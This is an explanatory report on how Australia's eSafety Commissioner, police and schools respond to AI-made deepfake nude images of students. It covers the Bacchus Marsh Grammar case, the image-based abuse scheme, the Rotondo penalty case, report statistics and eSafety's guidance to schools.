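# The eSafety Commissioner's response to deepfake abuse in Australian schools

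## The Bacchus Marsh Grammar case and who had to respond

The eSafety Commissioner is Australia's independent online safety regulator. Julie Inman Grant still held the post in October 2026, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). "eSafety" usually means her whole office. Its powers come from the Online Safety Act 2021. Since 2024 it has had to deal with a new problem in schools, where students have used AI tools to make fake nude images of classmates and teachers.

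A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Image-based abuse means sharing an intimate image of a person without consent, or threatening to share one, and eSafety counts fake images as well as real ones. A nudify service is an app or website that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. When the person is under 18, eSafety calls the result child sexual exploitation material.

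### Fifty students and one arrest

In June 2024 someone made fake nude images of about 50 girls in Years 9 to 12 at Bacchus Marsh Grammar, a private school with more than 2,300 students north-west of Melbourne. The principal, Andrew Neal, said the girls' faces came from photos on social media (Hales, *Bacchus Marsh Grammar*). One mother told ABC radio that the accounts were all private (EducationHQ). If she was right, whoever took the photos was probably a follower the girls had accepted, and privacy settings would not have helped much.

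Victoria Police heard that someone had sent images to a person in the Melton area through an online platform on Friday 7 June. The news agency AAP reported that the same mother found out on Saturday, when she picked up her 16-year-old daughter from a sleepover. The school learned of the images on Monday, according to Public Spectrum. By Wednesday, police had arrested a teenage boy and released him pending further inquiries.

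Press accounts differ on which platforms were involved and what happened on 7 June. Hales mentions only Snapchat, while The Conversation and Whitson (2024), in *Principals say parents need to be vigilant*, report that the images were on both Instagram and Snapchat. According to Cyber Daily's *eSafety Commissioner calls for stronger GenAI safeguards in wake of deepfake arrest*, police learned of the incident on 7 June, but in the police account that Hales reported, somebody sent the images that day.

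A bigger disagreement is whether the boy went to the school. Women's Agenda's *Male student arrested after deepfake pornographic images of 50 female students circulated* calls him a student, as does Cyber Daily. The Daily Aus' *Teen arrested over AI-generated nudes of girls at a Victorian school* treats this as unknown. About two weeks after the arrest, Whitson described him on the ABC's 7.30 program as a former student. He may have left the school in the meantime, which would reconcile most of these accounts, but none of the reporters says so.

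The outcome got much less coverage than the arrest. *Two students suspended after AI-generated nudes of Gladstone Park Secondary College teens*, Huang's 7NEWS report on another school the following year, mentions in one sentence that a 17-year-old boy, presumably the one arrested, received a caution for allegedly circulating the images. Huang does not date the caution or say who made the images.

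### Police, school and regulator

Victoria Police were responsible for the criminal investigation, as they can seize devices and interview suspects. For that reason, eSafety now advises schools to call police first, get an event number, and then report to eSafety. It published this advice after the Bacchus Marsh case in its *Guide to responding to image-based abuse involving AI deepfakes*, part of its Toolkit for Schools, a set of guides on online incidents.

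The school had to look after the students, discipline any of its own students who had taken part, and report what it knew. Bacchus Marsh Grammar contacted police and offered the affected students support from its wellbeing staff. School staff may also have a legal duty to report, because state and territory mandatory reporting laws require certain professions, including teachers, to report suspected child abuse. eSafety has since written to education ministers urging them to make sure schools meet this duty. A school can suspend or expel only its own students, so Bacchus Marsh Grammar could have punished the boy only if he was enrolled there, which remains unsettled.

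eSafety cannot arrest anyone, lay criminal charges or discipline a student. It works to get images off the internet, and it can order the person who posted them to take further steps, such as deleting the copies on their devices.

### How the image-based abuse scheme works

eSafety does this through a scheme in the Online Safety Act, and sets out its reading of the rules in eSafety's *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025). The details here follow the January 2025 edition. eSafety updated the guidance again that November, according to eSafety's *Regulatory guidance* page.

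The process usually starts with a complaint, which can come from the person in the image or anyone she authorises. A parent or guardian can complain without that authority for a child under 16, or for someone who cannot manage their own affairs because of a mental or physical condition. The group runs from Year 9 to Year 12, so the parents of a 15-year-old can go to eSafety on their own, but the parents of a 17-year-old normally need her agreement. A school, including its principal, also needs authority to make a formal complaint for a student, and eSafety asks for a declaration to confirm it. The complainant does not have to know who posted the image or report it to the platform first. Either the person shown or the person responsible must ordinarily live in Australia.

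eSafety then has to be satisfied that the picture is an "intimate image". The definition covers images that show, or appear to show:

- a person's genital or anal area, bare or in underwear;
- the breasts of a person who identifies as female, transgender or intersex;
- private activity, such as undressing, showering or sex;
- a person without religious or cultural attire that they consistently wear in public.

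eSafety's image-based abuse scheme covers deepfakes. It also covers a nude photo of a stranger if someone tags it with a girl's name, because viewers will take it to be her. It usually doesn't cover drawings and cartoons. eSafety told a Senate committee in 2024 that all its complaint schemes already covered synthetic material (*Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement*).

The image must also show the person in circumstances where an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy. So far, using a publicly available photo to make a fake has not stopped it from meeting this test. In the Federal Court case described below, the man found his source photos online, and the judge was still satisfied that every image met the definition. The test seems to concern the scene the image appears to show rather than the source photo.

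Consent is a defence only if it is express, voluntary and informed, and nobody under 18 can legally give it. A boy therefore could not use a 16-year-old classmate's agreement as a defence.

The scheme covers sharing and threats to share. It does not cover making a fake and keeping it on a phone, which may well be a crime and is a matter for police and the school. eSafety also says it can generally do nothing when an unknown blackmailer has sent an image only by private message or has not put it online. That warning is about sexual extortion, but images that students share in closed chats probably raise a similar difficulty, since there is no public page to take down.

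When there is something to remove, eSafety typically asks the platform informally first, because platforms tend to act faster on a request than on a formal order. If a company has ignored requests before, or seems likely to, eSafety can go straight to a removal notice. The notice can go to the platform or to the user who posted the image, and it requires them to take all reasonable steps to remove the image within 24 hours, or longer if eSafety allows it. The 24 hours start with the notice, so they do not include any time that passes before the complaint or during eSafety's investigation. Removing an image from one platform also does not remove copies that other people have saved, as The Conversation pointed out in the week of the Bacchus Marsh arrest.

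eSafety also has a power aimed at the person rather than the image. If someone has broken the ban on posting intimate images without consent, it can give them a remedial direction, which is an order to do specified things that make a repeat less likely. For a student, that could mean deleting every copy.

### What happens when someone ignores a notice

Failing to comply with a removal notice is itself a breach of the Act, to the extent that the person was able to comply. eSafety can respond with a formal warning, an infringement notice (in effect a fine), an enforceable undertaking or an injunction, or it can ask a court for a civil penalty. The maximum civil penalty for an individual is 500 penalty units, or $156,500 at the unit value of $313 that applies until the end of June 2026. A company can face five times as much.

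eSafety has tested these powers in court against Anthony Rotondo, in what it told the judge was the first civil penalty case under the Act. The facts are in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025). Between November 2022 and May 2023 Rotondo posted 12 deepfakes of six Australian residents on a website that Justice Longbottom chose not to name. On 5 May 2023 eSafety emailed him a removal notice covering two of the images, together with a remedial direction. He replied that evening that he did not live in Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me". Over the next three weeks he posted six more images, some of them in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. He did not pay the two infringement notices that followed, of about $3,300 each.

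Nothing changed until Rotondo flew from the Philippines to Queensland in October. eSafety started proceedings on 19 October and got an injunction the next day. Rotondo responded by emailing the confidential court papers, with further deepfakes attached, to eSafety and 49 other addresses. The Federal Court of Australia fined him $25,000 for contempt in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023). Queensland police arrested him on 27 October over other matters. From about 3 November, while in custody, he gave eSafety's investigators his login details, and they removed the images. This was six months after he was given a notice with a 24-hour deadline. Longbottom accepted that the images would probably never have come down without Rotondo's cooperation.

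In September 2025 Longbottom ordered Rotondo to pay $343,500. Of this, $303,500 was for posting the images, $20,000 for ignoring the removal notice and $20,000 for ignoring the remedial direction. The six images he posted after the notice cost him $35,000 each, about double the rate for the earlier ones, because Longbottom saw them as deliberate defiance. The penalty was a small fraction of what the law allowed. Each day of non-compliance counts separately, so the theoretical maximum for the removal notice alone was above $26 million. Rotondo told the court he had no money, so the Commonwealth may not collect much of the penalty.

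According to published descriptions, none of the six people in that case were school students or staff. In its contempt judgment, the Federal Court of Australia called them Australian public figures, and eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* refers to "several high-profile Australian women". AAP reported that a separate criminal case against the same man began after someone emailed deepfakes of students and teachers to a Brisbane school. A jury found him guilty of 17 offences, including distributing child exploitation material. He received two years in prison around the start of September 2026, time he had already served on remand, according to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026). The prison sentence came from a police prosecution, while eSafety's penalty was for images of other people. The penalty shows how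 far eSafety can go against a defiant adult, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a teenager posts pictures of classmates.

### The criminal law and the caution

Federal law treats a fake sexual image of a person under 18 as child abuse material, and making or sharing one is an offence. These were the relevant offences for most, and perhaps all, of the Bacchus Marsh images. Huang adds that people who receive such images could also face serious consequences, and in a school that might include many students.

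The federal law that tends to get the attention, the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024, covers only adults. The government introduced the bill on 5 June 2024, two days before the images circulated, and Parliament passed it later that year. A person who transmits sexual material of an adult without consent, real or AI-made, faces up to six years in prison, or seven if they also created it. Making a fake of an adult without transmitting it is not an offence under the Act, but Victoria already had its own offence for creating one, as The Conversation noted at the time. In a school, the Act protects teachers and any Year 12 student who has turned 18.

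A caution, which is a formal police warning that deals with a matter without taking it to court, may look light next to maximum sentences like these. Police use cautions mainly with young people. eSafety's guide for schools lists other responses for under-18s, including diversion programs, restorative approaches, supervised orders and counselling, on the grounds that education and accountability can work better than punishment alone. At 17, the boy was young enough for this kind of treatment. None of the reports gives the police's reasons, and it is hard to judge whether the caution was lenient without knowing what he admitted or what the evidence showed.

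A caution would not have prevented eSafety from acting, because it is not a conviction. A court cannot impose a civil penalty on someone already convicted over the same conduct.

### What eSafety did for the Bacchus Marsh students

The public record does not show whether eSafety used any of its powers in this case. Inman Grant commented on it several times that June. In a statement published by Cyber Daily, she said her office had "a very high success rate in getting this distressing material down" and called on AI companies to build in safeguards from the start. She told AAP that such images can be devastating for the person in them. In her interview with Whitson, she argued for new industry standards, which are binding rules for online services under the Online Safety Act. She did not say in any of these remarks whether a student or parent had complained, whether her staff had contacted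 Instagram or Snapchat, or whether they had issued a removal notice or a remedial direction. The only removal effort reported in the press was by the school, which Neal said was working with police to have the images taken down, according to Public Spectrum.

eSafety may have acted despite this silence. Complaints of this kind involve children, and its usual first step, an informal request to a platform, leaves no public record. But the "very high success rate" refers to complaints in general, and nobody outside the office can tell whether it covers these 50 students.

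### Salesian College and Gladstone Park

Weeks earlier, a student at Salesian College in Melbourne had used AI to make sexually explicit images of a teacher, and the school expelled him. Women's Agenda gives his age as 15 and dates the case to May 2024. The child abuse material offences did not apply because the teacher was an adult, and the federal deepfake law was not yet in force, which left mainly Victorian law. She could have complained to eSafety only if he had shared the images or threatened to, and The Conversation mentions only that he made them.

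The case at Gladstone Park Secondary College, in Melbourne's north-west, was more like the one at Bacchus Marsh. Noack's *Gladstone Park Secondary College* reported that in 2025 someone altered formal photos of students, and explicit versions went around online and in group chats. SBS's *Police investigating 'despicable' alleged deepfake porn images of female students* reported that police believed up to 60 students could be affected. The school suspended two Year 11 students. Police heard about the images on a Thursday and arrested a 16-year-old boy the next day, then released him pending further inquiries. Huang wrote that police had not yet spoken to the two suspended students, which suggests that the boy was a third person and that the school and the police were dealing with different people at that point. Huang's report includes comments from the police, the principal, the state education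 department and the premier, but does not mention eSafety.

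## What the rise in reports to eSafety shows

Most of what the public knows about cases like these comes from the press, but eSafety also receives reports through its image-based abuse scheme. Since June 2025 it has cited these reports as evidence that deepfake abuse among students is growing fast, but its public statements have usually given the rate of growth without the number of reports.

### "More than doubled"

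On 27 June 2025, eSafety announced that reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images, including deepfakes, had "more than doubled" in the past 18 months, compared with the total for the seven years before. In four out of five of these reports, the target was female.

The wording is odd because it compares a change over 18 months with a total over seven years. eSafety may have meant that it received more than twice as many reports in the 18 months as in the seven years. The monthly rate would then be at least 9.3 times as high (2 × 84 ÷ 18). Or it may have meant that its running total had doubled, so that the 18 months brought about as many reports as the seven years had. The monthly rate would then be about 4.7 times as high (84 ÷ 18). Either increase is much larger than a doubling of the monthly rate. In *Girls targeted as numbers of deepfake images double*, the AAP journalist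 Sciberras wrote that the sharing of explicit deepfakes of underage Australians had doubled in 18 months, but eSafety had counted reports, and nobody had measured how much sharing there was.

The base period is also uncertain. Seven years before the start of 2024 is the start of 2017, but the Online Safety Act dates only from 2021, so many of the earlier reports must have been made under older arrangements. If eSafety started taking such reports later than 2017, the base period is shorter and the rise is smaller. A six-year base would reduce the two multiples to 8 and 4.

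The bigger problem was that eSafety would not disclose how many reports it had received, as SBS's *'A crisis': Urgent warning to Australian schools over 'nudify' apps* reported. Readers could not tell whether the total had gone from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. eSafety repeated the claim in September without giving a count, and it still referred to "the past 18 months" even though more than two months had passed.

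### The numbers behind the percentages

Some absolute counts came out in 2026 under freedom of information law, in two briefing papers that staff prepared for Senate hearings: eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026) for February and eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026) for May. Both count reports of digitally altered intimate images from people of all ages. The January to March row below is the difference between the two briefs' figures, so it would be slightly off if eSafety revised its earlier numbers.

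| Period | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| July to December | 25 | 55 |
| January to March | 10 | 45 |
| Nine months together | 35 | 100 |

These reports nearly tripled in a year, while reports to the scheme as a whole rose 39 per cent. They still made up only 100 of 6,664 reports, or 1.5 per cent. Almost half of all reports concerned sexual extortion, which usually means a threat to share intimate images unless the victim pays. Complaints about all image-based abuse peaked at 9,765 in 2022–23, well before the alarm about schools, and had fallen 36 per cent to 6,279 by 2024–25, according to figures released by eSafety (2026).

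Neither brief separates children from adults, or schools from other settings, but the counts allow a rough estimate of the numbers behind "more than doubled". The 35 reports came from nine months in the middle of the 18-month period. If the other nine months were similar, eSafety received about 70 reports over the 18 months from people of all ages, and fewer from children. The total for the previous seven years would then be below 35 (five a year) if the 18-month figure was more than twice as large, or below 70 (ten a year) if the running total had more than doubled. eSafety may have counted differently in June 2025, but the claim probably described a rise from a handful of reports a year to a few dozen.

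The number of reports also doesn't measure the number of victims or incidents, because one report may cover many students and many students may never report. Police believed that the images at Gladstone Park could affect up to 60 students, which is more than the number of reports eSafety received from the whole country in the nine months to March 2025. eSafety's illegal content team may also have counted some school cases among the 14,222 complaints about child sexual abuse material it received between July 2025 and March 2026. The May brief does not give the number of those complaints that involved AI.

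eSafety made its most recent claim about children in a July 2026 advisory on school photos, writing that it received twice as many reports from under-18s about altered intimate images "last year". It presumably meant 2025 compared with 2024, which would fit the all-ages figures, but it again gave no count.

### "Almost weekly"

In the September 2025 release, Inman Grant said that deepfake image-based abuse was "erupting across Australian schools almost weekly", but eSafety gave no data for this. By 17 October the claim was slightly stronger. The headline of ABC News' *Deepfake image-based abuse happening at least once a week in schools* (2025) attributed it to eSafety data. Inman Grant addressed a meeting of education ministers that day.

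The closest published figure is the 55 reports from July to December 2025, or about two a week. If half of them came from schools, and each concerned a separate incident, "weekly" would be about right. But nobody has published the share that came from schools or the number of separate incidents. Inman Grant may also have been relying on what schools told her staff directly, which the complaint figures might not include.

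A Sydney case shows why the number of reports can differ from the number of incidents. On the night of Wednesday 15 October, more than a dozen parents went to Eastwood Police Station about explicit images altered to include the faces of girls at a Sydney high school. A male student who had received the images had alerted the school, according to *Warnings for explicit deepfakes, 'image-based abuse' amid rise of AI technology* (Viñales, 2025). The ABC understood that fellow students had altered the images and shared them online, and police sources said they were investigating a report that AI was involved. The article does not mention any complaint to eSafety. If a dozen of those parents had each complained to eSafety, this one incident would have made up more than a fifth of the national total for that half-year.

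Raffaele Ciriello, an information systems researcher at the University of Sydney, told Viñales that there were "hundreds if not thousands" of documented cases in Australia, and at least half a dozen in which someone had targeted large numbers of teenage girls. The latter cases are closer to what happened in these schools, but the article gives no source for either figure.

### The 100 reports about anonymous accounts

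In the first three months of 2026, anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff led to more than 100 reports to eSafety, according to its July 2026 publication *School photo posts vulnerable to emerging AI threat*. This is a different figure from the 100 reports in the May brief. The material included AI-generated dance videos, face swaps, memes and made-up stories about principals and teachers. Almost all of it used pictures from schools' own websites or social media accounts. Many people reported it through the adult cyber abuse scheme, which covers seriously harmful material even if it isn't sexual.

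Most of these reports were therefore not about fake nudes of students. The briefs support this, since they imply only about 45 reports of altered intimate images in those three months, across all ages and settings. In the same release, Inman Grant referred separately to "a significant number" of recent cases of AI-generated child sexual exploitation material in schools, but gave no figure. Human Rights Watch (2026), apparently describing the same 100 reports, lists sexualised deepfakes of children and staff among the material. Some of the reports may have involved such deepfakes, but eSafety's own list does not mention them.

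### More abuse or more reporting

Inman Grant has argued that the problem is worse than her figures show. In June 2025 she said "we suspect" that reports did not show everything, and by September she was "certain" that they were only a small part of the total.

There are good reasons to think Inman Grant is right that the reports understate the abuse. eSafety told ABC News that victims often don't know someone has used their image. Inman Grant said that schools were not always reporting criminal allegations to police or telling families that eSafety could help. Shahriar Kaisar, who researches generative AI at RMIT University, told SBS that young people share these images in messaging apps, where outsiders see very little.

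But under-reporting explains why the numbers are low, not why they rose. Part of the rise probably came from eSafety's own publicity. On 27 June 2025 it urged schools to report deepfakes, four days before the start of the nine months in which it counted 100 reports. It ran webinars on deepfakes that July and August, and by the end of March its training team had presented to more than 99,000 people on various online safety topics. If this publicity worked, reports would have risen even if the amount of abuse had stayed the same.

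People were reporting more online abuse in general, too. The police-led Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation received nearly 83,000 reports of child sexual abuse material in 2024–25, up 41 per cent, according to The Week's *Big tech companies are still failing to tackle child abuse material online* (2026). If reports of altered images had grown only as fast as reports to the rest of eSafety's image-based abuse scheme, they would have risen from 35 to about 49. The other 51 need a more specific explanation, such as more deepfakes or more awareness that eSafety deals with them. Abuse very likely did increase, because the tools are so cheap and easy to use, but the complaint figures can't show by how much.

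### What young people say in surveys

Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also reach people who never complained to anyone. The Australian Cybercrime Observatory surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in early 2026. According to *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a post by federal MP Kate Chaney on her website, at least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had.

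Australia has roughly 300,000 people in each year of age, so one in 25 people aged 16 to 18 would be about 36,000. This overstates the number of victims because it includes their friends, and several friends can know the same victim. But even if only a tenth were victims themselves, there would be about 3,600 in this age group alone. Their experiences could go back several years, so the comparison with eSafety's 100 reports in nine months is loose, but the gap is large enough to make serious under-reporting likely.

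The survey was not limited to images made by classmates, and a single survey cannot show a trend. It may also miss the students most at risk now. eSafety's Youth Council, a group of young advisers, wrote in eSafety's *The Digital Landscape* (2026) that Years 7 to 9 were the worst affected by deepfake abuse. The council gave no numbers, but if it is right, most of the students at greatest risk were too young for the survey, and many respondents had left Year 9 before nudify services became common.

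### "Up to 98 per cent"

eSafety's best-known measure of success is its removal rate. In both June and September 2025, Inman Grant put it at "up to 98 per cent in cases of image-based abuse". Neither release gives the period or says what the percentage is a share of, and "up to" suggests that it was a best result.

The Senate briefs give removal rates below 98 per cent. Between July 2025 and March 2026, eSafety sent platforms 911 complaint notifications, which are voluntary requests to review material, and recorded removal in 74 per cent of cases. About half of the notifications concerned user accounts, and 69 per cent of those led to removal. The rate was 79 per cent, including partial removals, for notifications about specific web addresses, which are closer to what a student with a fake image online would need. eSafety also sent 23 service provider notifications, which are more formal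 but still do not oblige a platform to act, and 87 per cent of those worked. The 98 per cent figure may come from an earlier period or a different way of counting cases, but about three in four is a safer figure on the recent evidence. The briefs do not include removal times or a separate rate for deepfakes.

Most of the failures involved pornography sites, especially those that specialise in hacked or leaked images. Some keep changing hosting companies or hide who hosts them, and others run automatically with no moderator to contact. eSafety issued no removal notices under the image-based abuse scheme in those nine months. Its staff explained that platforms often remove material without one, but they also wrote in the same set of briefing papers that more providers were failing to act unless they received a formal notice. A notice could get a mainstream platform to act after it has ignored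 a request, though it might do little against a site with a hidden host.

These percentages all leave out cases in which eSafety had nothing to ask a platform to remove. In 43 per cent of image-based abuse reports, someone had threatened to share an image, so there was no posted material to take down. The percentages also leave out copies that students have saved on their phones or shared in private chats, as happened at Gladstone Park, so an image can count as removed while many students still have it. eSafety could deal with some of these copies through remedial directions, but it rarely gives them. It recorded 14 between 2021–22 and the end of 2025, for all kinds of image-based abuse, and only one in the last six months of that period.

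## What eSafety tells schools to do

eSafety cannot give orders to schools, so it has tried to influence them through advice, training and letters to education ministers. Inman Grant sent the first letter in June 2025, urging ministers to make sure schools followed child protection laws, including mandatory reporting. She said this was "not always happening", judging by public cases and by what people in the education sector had told her office. She did not say how many schools had failed to report. Cyber Daily's *eSafety Commissioner warns schools and carers of rising impact of deepfakes* (2025) carried the news on 27 June, the day eSafety added its first guide on deepfakes to the Toolkit for Schools. Inman Grant wrote to the ministers again that December, according to eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), a collection of briefing papers for the Senate.

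The guide is general advice with no legal force, so a principal who ignores it does not break the law by doing so. eSafety disclaims liability for it and tells schools to read it alongside the child protection laws and policies that apply to them. A teacher who fails to make a mandatory report may break the law. *Quick reference guides for responding to online safety incidents*, another part of eSafety's toolkit, gives priority to a school's own incident procedures.

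The deepfake guide never mentions mandatory reporting by name, although eSafety released it alongside a letter on that subject. A companion document, eSafety's *Guide to responding to image-based abuse, including sexual extortion*, tells staff to take any incident to the principal, meet their mandatory reporting obligations and seek advice from their student protection team. A mandatory report normally goes to the state's child protection authority, so calling the police may not meet the obligation.

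### The steps

eSafety revised the deepfake guide in March 2026. In that version, eSafety tells schools to do roughly the following:

1. Find out whether the images show a student or staff member in a sexual or intimate context without consent. Tell the principal, and choose one member of the leadership team to run the response.
2. Put the safety of the people affected first, and give them a say in decisions.
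3. Describe the images in writing and note where they are, without storing explicit material.
4. Report to police and get an event number.
5. Report to eSafety as well if someone has shared the images online or threatened to.
6. Keep students' families informed about what the school is doing.
7. Support the victims, tell them they are not to blame, and bring in a counsellor or an outside service.
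8. Hold the creator accountable under the school's policies, and consider restorative approaches, which aim to repair the harm as well as punish.

The companion guide is stricter about evidence. Staff should avoid looking at the images and should never copy, screenshot or delete them, partly because doing so may be unlawful. They can take a student's phone temporarily if school policy allows it, but if the student refuses, they should wait for police or a parent's consent. They should not formally interview students or ask for written statements, because that is a job for police.

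### What changed between the two versions

eSafety kept the steps in the same order but rewrote its account of the law. In June 2025 it told schools that creating and sharing sexual deepfakes "can be a criminal offence in some states" when the person responsible is under 18. In the March 2026 version, it calls this a federal offence. That was already the law in 2025, and eSafety said in a press release that June that making such an image was illegal. A school that relied on the first guide could have wrongly decided it had no crime to report. The new wording is slightly too broad because it includes fakes of teachers that a student made but never sent to anyone.

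eSafety also relaxed its advice on training. In 2025 it said that all staff "need" professional learning on serious online incidents, and in 2026 it said only that they "can be trained". It added a note for students under 16, whom the major social media platforms have had to keep from holding accounts since December 2025. These students can ask for help even if the abuse happened on a platform they were too young for, because the law penalises the platform and not the child.

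### An invented case

Suppose Ana, who is 15, tells her teacher that her classmate Tom has posted a fake nude of her in a group chat. She has also heard that Tom made a fake nude of Beth, who is 16, and kept it on his phone, but Beth does not know about it.

The teacher tells only the principal, who puts her deputy in charge. The deputy asks Ana who is in the chat, when the picture appeared and what would help her feel safe. He writes down her answers and the usernames but does not look at the picture. He takes Tom's phone, as school policy allows, and keeps a record of who has handled it. He doesn't question Tom. Then he calls the police and gets an event number.

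Tom has shared Ana's picture, so the deputy can help Ana report it to eSafety if Ana agrees. Her parents could also complain for her, as she is under 16. eSafety may struggle to remove the picture from a private chat, but it could order Tom to delete his copies.

eSafety's scheme doesn't cover Beth's picture, because Tom has neither shared it nor threatened to. The school still has to act, since the guide applies to images that someone keeps on a device. Police can investigate because making the image is an offence, and they are the only ones who can seize the phone. The deputy also has to work out how to tell Beth, or whether to leave that to her parents. The guide notes that victims may not know an image exists, but it has no specific advice on how to tell them.

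### Police first

eSafety said in June 2025 that victims consistently name fast removal as their main concern, and in the same release it advised reporting to police before eSafety. The delay need not be long. A school can report to eSafety without an event number, so it could make both reports within an hour. Calling police first also has a real advantage, because a student who hears about a complaint may wipe his phone.

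A bigger risk is that eSafety's publications give conflicting instructions. In a 2026 advisory on school photos, eSafety says it is often best to report harmful content to the platform first. Much of that advisory concerns non-sexual fakes, but a principal in a hurry could easily apply this advice to a nude image. If someone is blackmailing a student, the companion guide directs schools to the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation instead.

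The advice on deleting images is also inconsistent. The advisory eSafety issued with the first guide suggested that a child who has made a deepfake could take responsibility by deleting it, apologising or reporting it. The companion guide tells schools not to delete anything, because police may need it. A parent who followed the advisory could destroy evidence before police saw it.

Some victims may not want police involved. The same advisory lists reasons why students stay silent, including a fear that adults will go to the police before the students are ready. Under the quick reference guides, a school needs a student's consent to report image-based abuse to eSafety, but it must report child sexual abuse material to police even if the student objects. Students therefore have less control over the response than the guide's language about "agency" suggests.

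### Charges, discipline and apologies

eSafety calls the same act a federal crime and something that schools can deal with restoratively. The two approaches are compatible if police decide first. According to the companion guide, they consult the affected students and their families, then choose between an educative or restorative approach and an investigation that could lead to charges. If a school arranged an apology before that decision, it could interfere with the investigation or put pressure on the victim to forgive. The quick reference guides seem to recognise this, since they advise restoring relationships only in suitable cases and warn that schools may not be able to resolve critical incidents themselves.

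School discipline is harder to reconcile with eSafety's advice. Principals would normally hear a student's side before suspending him, but eSafety tells schools not to interview the student formally. It doesn't explain how to reach a fair decision without a formal interview. If the school waits for police to finish investigating, the victim could spend weeks in the same classroom as the boy who made the image.

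### The Friends School

eSafety wants schools to share information only with people who need it. It also wants them to keep families informed and to consider a message to the whole school. These aims came into conflict at The Friends School in Hobart, where deepfake pornography depicted 21 female students. Writing for the ABC, Costelloe (2026), in *AI Deepfakes are in Our Schools*, reported that the school had advised parents not to tell their daughters about the images, according to the parents. They told them anyway. They said the girls felt silenced and unsupported, and did not know which of their friends had been told.

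The school replied that it had acted on advice from police and experts. It said it could not address deepfakes on its own because someone had created the images on personal devices outside school hours.

According to the parents' account, the advice was hard to reconcile with either version of eSafety's guide, because a girl who doesn't know about an image can't take part in decisions about it. The companion guide lets a school withhold information from parents if sharing it could hamper a police investigation, but here the parents knew and the girls did not. If police did ask for silence, eSafety's guidance did not make clear whether the school should follow police or involve the victims. Costelloe does not quote the police or say what they advised.

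The Sexual Assault Support Service told Costelloe that parents may have reasons not to tell a child, such as her age or mental health, but that it encourages openness where possible. That seems a better starting point than a blanket rule for 21 families. The secret was also unlikely to last, since any of the girls could hear about the images from a classmate.

eSafety says that the wellbeing of distressed students should guide a school's response regardless of when or where the incident happened. The school's point about personal devices is therefore less relevant to supporting students. It is a fair point about investigation, because a school has little power over what students do on their own phones at home.

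### What educators say about prevention

There is little research on what students want from schools in these cases. Respect Victoria's *‘Your image belongs to you’* is about young people, but its researchers held focus groups with a small group of educators from Body Safety Australia, who teach respectful relationships in schools. They did not interview any young people, and they describe the study as exploratory. They also found very little data on how children use nudify tools.

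The study still offers some support for treating young offenders differently from adults. It cites research that harmful sexual behaviour by young people is most common between 12 and 15, and it recommends responses designed for children. It also gives more weight than eSafety's guide does to social influences on boys, including algorithms that push misogynistic videos to them.

To prevent deepfake abuse, Respect Victoria proposes teaching "image autonomy", a term coined by Body Safety Australia's chief executive. It means a person's right to decide whether to be in a photo, how others may use or alter it, and who sees it. eSafety's guide suggests similar lessons on consent but focuses them on sexual deepfakes and the law. Lessons on image autonomy could start much earlier, with an ordinary class photo. Schools would also have to respect image autonomy when they post pictures of students.

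### Whether schools use the guide

eSafety publishes figures on how many people its school programs reach. In April 2026 it had 1,467 eSafety Champions, staff who promote online safety in their schools. It equates this with about 15 per cent of Australia's 9,673 schools, although the share would be lower if any school had more than one. Outside providers that eSafety endorses reached 1.37 million students and about 53,000 educators in 2024–25, on all online safety topics. Four times a year eSafety also meets a council of 60 representatives from government, Catholic and independent schools, and it has made deepfakes a priority at these meetings.

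None of these figures measures how many schools have read the deepfake guide, followed it or found it helpful. The briefing papers describe a $1.6 million evaluation of the under-16 social media restrictions, which will follow more than 4,000 families over two years. Their section on deepfakes in schools lists publications, webinars and meetings but no evaluation.

There are some signs that many schools don't follow the advice. eSafety's staff wrote that they offer help when a school contacts them or when they learn of a problem another way, such as through media reports. This suggests that journalists sometimes hear about an incident before eSafety does.

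The low number of reports to eSafety supports the same conclusion, because the quick reference guides ask for a separate report for each student, and an incident as large as the one at The Friends School could produce 21 reports. This evidence is weak, though, because the current guides date only from March 2026, some victims will have refused consent, and some images were never shared.

### The advisory on school photos

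In late July 2026 eSafety issued an advisory about the photos that schools put online. It asks schools to consider what each photo adds, who can see it, and whether a name, uniform or location identifies the child. Schools could crop a photo, take it from further away or share it in a closed space, and should check whether old posts still need to be public. Consent should be active, informed and current. eSafety says that posting fewer photos, or none, reduces the risk but cannot remove it.

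The Buzz's *Permission to Publish in the Era of AI*, a response from a school marketing body, argues that consent is often the weak point. It cites the privacy regulator's view that consent isn't real if a person has "no real choice", and says schools are pressing families to agree. It blames habits formed over ten or fifteen years of cheap, popular Facebook posts more than bad intentions.

The advisory probably does more to protect teachers than girls whose classmates make fake nudes. eSafety justified it by citing the reports about anonymous accounts, which mostly used pictures from schools' own pages. Classmates can also copy a photo from social media, where the Bacchus Marsh pictures came from, or take a new one at school. Removing pictures from a school website would do little to prevent either.

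Human Rights Watch wants the law to put more of the burden on technology companies. In 2024, it found that AI developers were training models on photos of Australian children, including some that schools had posted. One of the datasets was LAION-5B. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), LAION, the organisation behind it, disputed that models could reproduce personal data verbatim and suggested that children or their guardians take the pictures offline. eSafety's advice to schools has a similar effect because it also relies on the people who post photos to reduce the risk.

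In its response to the advisory, Human Rights Watch called on the government to use its planned Children's Online Privacy Code to ban the scraping of children's photos for AI training and the digital replication or manipulation of their likenesses. The code must be registered by 10 December 2026, according to a public submission by steadytao (2026), and would bind online services, not students.

The second ban, on manipulating likenesses, is more relevant to schools. A student who uses a nudify service uploads the photo himself, so the service doesn't need to have scraped it beforehand. A ban on scraping would protect children's privacy and might make future models worse at producing such images, but it wouldn't disable existing ones. A ban on manipulating likenesses would apply to what the services do, though someone would still have to enforce it against companies that may be overseas.

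### The school-based reporting system

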